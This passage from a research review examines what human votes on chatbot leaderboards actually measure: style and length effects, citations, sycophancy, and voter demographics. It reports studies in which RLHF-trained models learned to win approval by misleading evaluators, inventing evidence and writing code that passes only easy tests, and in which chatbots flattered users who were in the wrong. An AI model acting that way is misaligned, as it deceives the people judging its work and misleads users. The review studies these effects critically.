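| Arena's text questions, 2024 | 0.249 | 56% |
| Search Arena, factual look-ups | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

The kind of question may affect the coefficient as much as the kind of voter does. *SciArena* presents its low coefficient as a sign that its votes are more reliable, but Search Arena's was almost as low when its ordinary visitors looked up facts.

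### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS published the ranks with different parts of the adjustment. Before the adjustment, five models on the list shared sixth place.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
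| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The largest changes were among models with an unusually elaborate or plain style. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts, although LMSYS described it as rising substantially.

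### Bold text, headings and lists

Answers with a lot of formatting are usually long as well, which makes it hard to say what each feature contributes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same overlap in the French votes. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were with one standard deviation more of each feature:

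| Feature | On its own | Allowing for other formatting | Also allowing for length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27% | 19% | 11% |
| Headings | 22% | 9% | 7% |
| Lists | 17% | 7% | 2% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Code blocks | 5% | 1% (not significant) | 2% |

An 11% increase in the odds would raise a 50% win rate to 52.6%. Varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than any kind of formatting, with 17% higher odds. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's, because the French study used the plain difference between two answers rather than dividing that difference by their sum.

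The association with bold text was much weaker in longer conversations. Allowing for the other features, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange and 3% higher odds when they voted after several. For a varied vocabulary, the figures were 16% and 14%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues may count for less once voters have seen more of each model. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

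### Emoji and a friendly tone

Emoji seem to have little effect on votes, but a friendly tone is weakly associated with winning. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to style control. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. In the human votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

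Those percentages don't account for length, formatting or which models wrote the answers. When the regression included these factors, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. The coefficient was 0.238 for length and practically zero (−0.004) for emoji. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Adding tone and emoji to the adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's.

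Arena announced that it would soon extend sentiment control to every category, but its public dataset of rankings now has no separate version with sentiment control. The dataset has rankings with and without style control for text, image input, web search and documents, but only one version of each ranking for website building, generated images and generated videos. The style-controlled text ranking was the default view on October 28, 2026, according to the model directory LLM Reference. For web search, Arena made the ranking without style control the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

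### Citations that don't support the claim

Answers based on a web search usually cite their sources, and many citations can make an answer look trustworthy even if nobody opens them. Miroyan and colleagues studied this using more than 12,000 votes that Search Arena collected over seven weeks in 2025. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). If two models were otherwise equal, the one with a one-standard-deviation lead in citations would win 55% of votes.

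The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims in about 800 conversations. They used a language model to split each answer into claims and to classify the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. They added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry regression.

Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as many extra votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Links to technology sites, community blogs and social media were associated with slightly more votes, and links to Wikipedia with slightly fewer. The rejected answers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough.

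Miroyan and colleagues warn that the mere presence of citations may influence users. But their evidence is a correlation, and a model that searches more widely may both cite more pages and give better answers. The model sonar-pro won 64% of its battles when it could use a lot of search material and 58% when it could use a medium amount. Voters did little to penalise irrelevant citations, but this doesn't show that adding such citations to an answer would win it more votes.

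Researchers seem to be more careful about citations in their own field. In *SciArena*, they preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

### Left or right, fast or slow

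Position is the easiest of these influences to test, because a site can place the answers at random. In the French votes, the first of the two models won 49.94% of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, so any average advantage for one side must be tiny. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the result could also reflect how the site balanced the published data, which makes it slightly weaker evidence about how people vote.

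The advantage Arena found for the left answer in ordinary chats may come from the lack of a tie button. Visitors there can only choose an answer or skip the vote, so people without a clear preference may click the first one.

The evidence on speed is weaker. In Scale AI's votes, answers that took longer to load won more often, even after controlling for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thinking, but slower models may also give better answers in ways the regression doesn't control for. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French site, suggests instead that fast answers may seem more fluent or reliable, but it doesn't measure this.

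Scale AI's users saw both answers appear at the same time, so the faster one usually finished first. The association may therefore reflect the wait itself, which answer people could finish reading first, or both. A site could test this by delaying a random selection of answers, or avoid the problem by showing both answers only when they are complete. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh.

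### Is a preference for formatting a bias?

Someone who asks how to appeal a tax bill may be right to prefer the answer with numbered steps and a bold deadline. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies on learning, with 12,201 participants, in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply the material. Length can also be useful. LMSYS gives the example of a chatbot that writes out its reasoning, which lengthens the answer and can improve it. If style control subtracts the votes that such answers earn, it removes credit for some of their real quality.

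Voters may also want different things. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how tastes vary, and found that users differ mainly over style, including readability, length, tone and formatting. A single length coefficient describes the average taste, so a user who likes short answers can't rely on it to choose a model.

There is also no good evidence that style control brings rankings closer to models' performance on other tests. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The rank correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each difference was small enough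 to be due to chance, and no benchmark covered more than 38 of the models.

The main argument for style control is that developers can easily add formatting. Scale AI tested models without telling them to use formatting, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. If a one-line instruction could have added the missing formatting, o3's lower place was weak evidence of its ability to answer questions. An unadjusted ranking also gives developers a reason to add formatting that wins votes without helping the reader.

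Which ranking is more useful depends on how the chatbot will be used. Someone who will use it without changing its style may care about the unadjusted ranking, since the formatting is part of what they get. A company that instructs the model on length and layout has more reason to look at the adjusted one. On the French site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because a large gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on style.

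### What a randomised rewrite can show

Suppose a model wins 70% of votes when its answer is the longer one and 50% when it isn't. This could happen because length impresses voters, or because the model writes more when it knows the subject well, even if voters don't care about length. Collecting more votes can't show which explanation is right.

Refusals create the same problem. They are often short, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found lower ratings for answers with refusals or disclaimers. Arena's original four features don't include refusals, so the regression may attribute lost votes to short length when refusals caused them. Even if researchers add refusals to the regression, it will still omit other differences between the answers.

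An experiment can separate the effect of formatting from that of content. Researchers would prepare two versions of a model's answers with the same words, one with bold text and headings and the other in plain paragraphs. Each voter would see one version, chosen at random, alongside another model's answer. Any consistent difference in win rate between the two versions must then come from the formatting.

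If bold text really raised the odds by 11%, an experiment would need about 11,500 decisive votes, half of them collected on each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is many votes for a small laboratory but very few for Arena. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

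Length is harder to test because the words added to make an answer longer can also change its content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) first compared pairs in which the longer answer was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of cases, and people chose the one designed to be better 66.9% of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers then asked the same model for a much longer version of the weaker answer, and 12 of the original judges made 300 new comparisons. But the new answers could differ in content as well as length, so the experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for better content. Researchers could instead add sentences that only repeat what the answer already says. If the longer answers then won more votes, that would be good evidence of a bias towards length.

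Even a perfect experiment on how formatting affects votes would not show whether voters are right to reward it. To find that out, researchers would also have to give readers a task, such as finding the deadline in an answer about taxes, and check whether those with the formatted version finish faster or make fewer mistakes.

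## Do users prefer answers that are correct and good for them?

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether they can deduct a home office from their taxes. The first gives a warm answer but wrongly says yes. The second correctly says no, but its answer is so dense that the user gives up halfway through and misses the filing deadline. The first answer scores higher on satisfaction (how the user feels about it), and the second scores higher on correctness. Both score poorly on benefit (how the user fares afterwards).

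A user's vote measures satisfaction. It is evidence that an answer is correct only if the user can recognise a wrong one, and evidence that it is good for the user only if what pleases people now also helps them later.

### Can lay raters tell when an answer is wrong?

People often prefer the more correct answer when they have the means to judge correctness. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of answers to the same question, with background material to consult. They rated 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the more correct answer 41 times, or 72% (95% interval 59% to 82%). A language model decided which answer was more correct, so some of the 16 mismatches may have been the model's mistakes.

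A visitor to a voting site usually has no such material and may know little about the subject. This helps explain why Arena's voters sometimes overlooked factual errors, as Chiang and colleagues noted.

The problem can be large in medical advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied answers to 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers. In one experiment, 96 lay people each judged ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

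| Answers | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the accurate GPT-3 answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones, but they called the great majority of both valid. Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of answer. An answer could count as "low accuracy" without being plainly wrong, for example if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". GPT-3 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but we can't infer from this whether people notice the ones that remain.

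*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested this more recently, with questions such as what to do about a partner who secretly tracks your phone. Participants rated how confident they would feel about following each answer and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that experts had rated perfect and answers that experts had faulted. This is weak evidence that people can't see the faults, because participants agreed so little with one another that the study could have missed a modest difference. But they gave one chatbot, Ruth, clearly lower confidence ratings than the others, so their ratings weren't pure noise.

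### Errors in a confident tone

People miss errors partly because they take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of answers and another group mark ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, and much more than factual errors did.

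The researchers then instructed the models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that they weren't unbiased experts, since they were checking their own hypothesis.

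People who dislike one quality of an answer could also rate its other qualities lower. When Hosking and colleagues showed people an answer to a different question, they marked more factual errors in it, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. So voters who are asked specifically about accuracy may still be influenced by an answer's other qualities.

### Training a model to win approval

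Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They use human judgments to train a second model that predicts which answers people will approve, then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. If people approve some wrong answers, the chatbot can raise its score by producing more like them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this using questions about long texts and programming problems, all with known solutions. In one version, the training signal came from a model trained on Arena votes, and in another, from people's judgments of similar arguments about texts. For programming, they imitated hurried reviewers by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged answers from before and after the training, without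 knowing which was which.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Texts, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the answers were hardly more correct. When the model got a question wrong both before and after training on Arena votes, people accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. When the model was trained on the other signal for texts, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance. The trained models learned to select or invent evidence for their answers, and to write programs that passed the simple tests a reviewer would think of but failed harder ones.

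The readers had three minutes for each question, on passages of about 5,000 tokens, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program. With more time they would probably have caught more errors. The models were also much smaller than today's chatbots, so the percentages don't apply to them. But the experiment compares the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that a model can win more approval without becoming more accurate. Such a model would rise in the ranking on a voting site.

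### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Many requests for advice have no answer that users could check with a search engine, and in these cases they may like agreement too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users or agree with them excessively. They examined how 11 models replied to people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. On average, the models took the person's side in 51% of these cases.

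Three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants then measured what such replies do. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either took that person's side or said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were with the flattering reply, on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust):

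| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

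So participants gave better ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the flattering one. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

One weakness of the comparison is that no group talked to a chatbot that weighed both sides. According to the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Users may therefore have rated the second chatbot lower partly because it was harsh, and the gap might be much smaller for a chatbot that disagreed tactfully.

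It is also unclear who was at fault in the live conversations. The researchers asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned users whatever they had done, so it may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, because outside readers had already judged them, but participants had nothing at stake in those disputes. All three experiments measured people's intentions straight after the reply, not what they did later.

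Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, either flattering or critical, so the results apply most directly to star ratings. The experiments don't show whether a voter who sees two chatbots give opposite verdicts would notice the flattery and discount it, or choose the chatbot that agrees. They do show that agreeing with the user can raise a chatbot's ratings even when other people think the user is wrong.

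### Equal ratings for different kinds of support

A chatbot can be comforting without agreeing that the user is right. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It replied once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend more often endorsed the user's view of who was to blame, while the therapist more often suggested another way to see the situation.

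Lay raters found both approaches about as helpful as the default. The 94 adults who read all three replies to a post gave the friend 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. Lay raters also had trouble finding endorsement when asked to look for it. In a sample of replies, a majority of them caught 18 of the 30 instances that two raters with clinical training both marked.

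The lay raters were not necessarily wrong about helpfulness. Some of the people who wrote the posts had presumably been treated badly, and agreeing with them may have been right. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how anyone felt after reading a reply, and their raters judged replies to other people's problems. But a developer who saw only the helpfulness ratings would not have known that the friend and the therapist behaved differently.

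### Did the better-liked model give better results?

To learn whether users prefer answers that are good for them, researchers have to measure both what users think and what happens to them. Health researchers have seldom measured both. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* identified ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. The evidence consisted mainly of people's reports of how they viewed and used chatbots. Even the experiments on following a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

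Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, measured both how users rated a model and how good their work with it was. They gave each of 162 participants one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A page first described the model truthfully or presented it as a better or worse one. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. They rated its usefulness and intelligence before and after the tasks, and GPT-5 scored what they had produced.

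Before starting, people who expected a better model than the one they received rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The model's description had no significant effect on the quality of the work, but stronger models did lead to better work.

The researchers also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The table shows by how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of the predictor:

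| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Morabito and colleagues' evidence is not strong enough to support their conclusion that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model. Asking whether a model met someone's expectations is nearly the same as asking whether their opinion of it rose, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. Someone who expected excellent work and got it would also show no change in opinion. And GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human raters' scores, and such noise makes any real link with quality look weaker than it is.

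Arena's votes are also blind, so a model's reputation can influence them only if voters recognise its style. The study's warning applies more to star ratings for a named product, because a company that advertises its new model as a breakthrough can influence users' opinions before they try it.

### Why a high correlation with tests can mislead

Models that rank high with voters broadly also do well on tests with an answer key, as they should if votes reflect correctness. The unadjusted French ranking, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Morabito and colleagues sorted their models into three levels by public rankings, citing Arena, and models in the higher levels produced better work. But those levels were far apart, with GPT-3.5 at the bottom and GPT-5 at the top.

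A correlation across a whole leaderboard depends heavily on such large differences. Suppose that vote scores and test scores have a correlation of 0.9 over all models. Differences in test performance then account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in vote scores, and everything else, such as tone, accounts for 19%. Now take only the leading models, and suppose their test scores are spread over a range one fifth as wide. Variation goes with the square of the spread, so the 81 shrinks to 81/25, or 3.2, while the 19 stays the same:

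correlation among the leaders = √(3.2 / (3.2 + 19)) = 0.38

If the scores follow normal distributions, votes and tests would agree on the better of two random models 86% of the time across the whole list, but only 62% of the time among the leaders. If the correlation across the whole list were 0.72 instead, they would agree on two leaders about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. A buyer choosing among the top five models therefore learns little about their accuracy from the whole ranking's correlation with a test.

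Votes and accuracy can rank models differently even if voters check every fact. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 18% of questions, and only B on 8%. On the other 74%, both are right or both are wrong, so voters choose by style, and 60% of them prefer B's. A then wins 18% + 0.4 × 74%, or 47.6% of votes, so B ranks first. If voters notice only half of the errors on questions that just one model answers correctly, and choose by style when they miss one, A's share falls to 43.8%. As models become more accurate, both will be right more often, and voters will choose by style more often.

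### When the user's verdict is the right measure

Votes are still useful for judging matters of taste. If someone wants a funny acronym, a birthday poem or a chatbot with a pleasant tone, there is no correct answer, and an expert who disagreed with them would only be adding another preference. Whether the user likes the result is most of what a developer needs to know.

Companionship is a harder case because, although users know best whether they enjoyed a conversation, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that an enjoyable conversation can change how people treat others. Asking the same users again after a month would respect their judgment and catch some of the harm they didn't see at first, but it would miss harm to other people, such as someone who never got an apology.

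Users may also notice things that experts neglect. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, had 191 people who care for children rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about infections. Guidelines for evaluating medical chatbots, which come mainly from experts and earlier literature, often include the number of aspects an answer covers as a criterion. That number made no significant difference to the caregivers' satisfaction, and many complained that answers were too long. Each extra point for usefulness on a five-point scale was associated with 2.5 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. Caregivers may well be right to want the next step first when a child is sick at night.

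The same caregivers had said beforehand that accuracy and credibility mattered most to them. But they could only rate how accurate an answer seemed, and the study didn't compare their ratings with the answers' actual accuracy. Their satisfaction is good evidence that an answer was usable, but someone with medical knowledge still has to check whether it was safe.

Experts make mistakes too. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The first three were among the four whose ratings had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy, so prejudice against AI may have led them to put some accurate answers in the low group. If so, the lay people who called those answers valid were right.

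## Does it matter who votes and what they ask?

A ranking based on votes depends on a sample of people and a sample of prompts. Suppose a site compares chatbot A, which writes better code, with chatbot B, which writes better letters. Programmers choose A in 70% of their votes, while everyone else chooses A in only 35% of theirs. If p is the programmers' share of the votes, then:

A's share of all votes = 0.70 × p + 0.35 × (1 − p)

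| Programmers' share of votes | A's share of votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | B |
| 43% | 50% | Neither |
| 60% | 56% | A |

The winner can change even when nobody's preference does, because the result depends on each group's share of the votes, which can differ from its share of the people. Programmers might prefer model A while everyone else prefers model B. If programmers are 30% of visitors but each votes three times as often as anyone else, they cast 56% of the votes and A wins. If everyone voted equally often, B would win.

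The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If everyone prefers A for code and B for letters, p is the share of prompts about code. On a site where voters write their own prompts, the sample of voters is hard to separate from the sample of prompts, because different people ask about different things.

### Arena's voters and their prompts

Outsiders know little about who votes on Arena. Arena lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among its participants, but gives no numbers. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), Khalaf, Wang and colleagues grouped the voters in Arena's public data by the language of their prompts, because the data contained nothing else about them.

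Of the conversations users voted on up to January 2024, 77% were in English, 5% were in Chinese and no other language reached 2%. The web-search version of the site had a more international group of users in 2025. Miroyan and colleagues found that 56% of its prompts were in English, 11% in Russian and 7% in Chinese. Based on their IP addresses, its 11,650 users came from 136 countries, with 19% in the United States and 10% in Russia.

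Language can change which model wins. Khalaf and colleagues repeatedly drew two languages at random, in proportion to their use, and checked whether voters in both preferred the same model. For the five most disputed pairs of models, voters in the two languages preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. Voters in languages other than English often preferred Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus was stronger overall. But these five pairs are the extreme cases, and two equally good models would produce different winners about half the time by chance.

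Chiang and colleagues used a program to sort Arena's early prompts by topic. It found 600 topics, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. They then took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. The sample is small and the judge was a model, but the gap between Python games and film recommendations is far too large to be chance. If users had asked only about films, the two models would have looked nearly equal.

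*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 leading models separately for each of Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. It used 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, which LMArena released with *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 12 categories, ChatGPT-4o in three, OpenAI's o3 in two, and three other models in one each. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a category with 2% of the data has about 2,800 votes, or at most 280 per model, which gives a margin of error of at least 40 points.

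### HUMAINE: the same models, different voters

To learn how voters' backgrounds affect a ranking, researchers have to know who the voters are. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK for the HUMAINE study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They set up 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country, and compared 28 models.

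Each participant chose a subject and talked to two unnamed models side by side. Both models received the same messages, and the participant had to send at least three before judging. The median conversation had six turns, far more than on Arena. Participants then picked the better model or declared a tie on five dimensions: core task performance and reasoning, communication style, interaction fluidity, trust and safety, and overall winner. The study collected 119,890 verdicts, five per comparison. Each person made about one comparison, so a few keen voters could not dominate the result.

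Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry method to allow for ties and for each rater's background:

advantage of A over B for one rater = difference in the models' general scores + difference in their adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics

A participant may be young, Hispanic and a Democrat, so a single preference could be related to any of the three. Estimating all the adjustments together helps show which one matters. The researchers then used census data to calculate a ranking for the two countries' populations.

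Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models on this measure. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries.

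These changes in rank may exaggerate the differences in preference. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a small change in votes could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own subjects, so the age gap may partly reflect what older and younger people asked about. Still, a company whose American customers are mostly under 35 could have picked a different model from the one ranked first overall.

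The share of ties depended heavily on the dimension. Participants called a tie in 65% of verdicts on trust and safety but only 10% of those on the overall winner. Ties made up 17% to 20% of verdicts on communication style, depending on age, and rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest for core task performance. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the many ties on trust and safety may mean that the models are similarly safe or that ordinary conversations seldom test safety. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information. A study needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons to get the same number of decisive votes when 65% of verdicts are ties as when 10% are.

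A model's rank also varied by dimension. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for core task performance but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second for interaction fluidity and twelfth for trust and safety.

All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. The data are public, so others can check the analysis. The study covers only two countries and didn't compare groups by gender or education.

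### PRISM: different tastes or different questions?

An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), also linked people's backgrounds to their ratings. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, also through Prolific. These included samples of about 300 people each from the US and the UK, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

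After completing a survey about their background and values, most participants held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant and two were about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest.

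The kind of conversation changed the ranking. Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Refusals lowered ratings, and models are more likely to refuse controversial requests, which may explain part of the difference.

Rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

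Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and open-weight models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. PRISM's conversations were more about culture and controversy and less about programming, but its participants were also different people, and they were paid. The comparison can't show which of these differences affected the results.

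Each participant rated only their own conversations, so the study can't fully separate people's tastes from their questions. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Of the tested links between background and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Low ratings from older people may therefore mean that they dislike a model's style or that the model is bad at planning trips.

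The researchers reduced this problem by analysing equal numbers of each kind of conversation. They also found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed between people within such groups. This is some evidence that people's tastes differ, but one person's ratings also vary by chance. A stronger test would have several people from each background rate the same answers.

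PRISM also shows that an overall winner may not be most people's favourite. In the US sample, the model that people chose most often would be the favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three random others, compared with 25% if people chose at random.

### Do developers and students rank chatbots alike?

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, could better separate the effect of who judges from the effect of the prompts because their groups judged the same conversations. They reused the 400 conversations with four chatbots that they had collected for ABC-Eval and compared four groups of judges: 46 students who had held the conversations, 8 other students, 32 paid crowd workers and 3 chatbot developers. Each group rated conversations from one to five on eight qualities and chose between pairs of conversations.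 The two smallest groups judged only part of the collection.

The groups agreed little about individual conversations, with alphas rarely above 0.5. To compare their overall results, the researchers looked at the gaps between the chatbots' scores, which don't depend on how generously a group rates. With star ratings, the students' and crowd workers' gaps rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The developers found larger gaps than the other groups did.

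The groups' results differed more when people chose between conversations than when they rated them, so Finch and colleagues recommend ratings. But the developers judged only 72 pairs, with each chatbot appearing in about 36, few enough that large differences could arise by chance. The study also measured gaps differently for ratings and choices. It included only three developers, so it can't show what developers in general prefer, but it suggests that a team shouldn't rely on its own staff to predict how customers will rank chatbots.

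### When the top of the list ignores a minority

Even with a perfect sample of users, combining their preferences is still a problem. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, where 60% of people rank them from A, the best, to F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry method puts A, B and C at the top, so someone who tries only the top three will miss F, the favourite of 40% of people.

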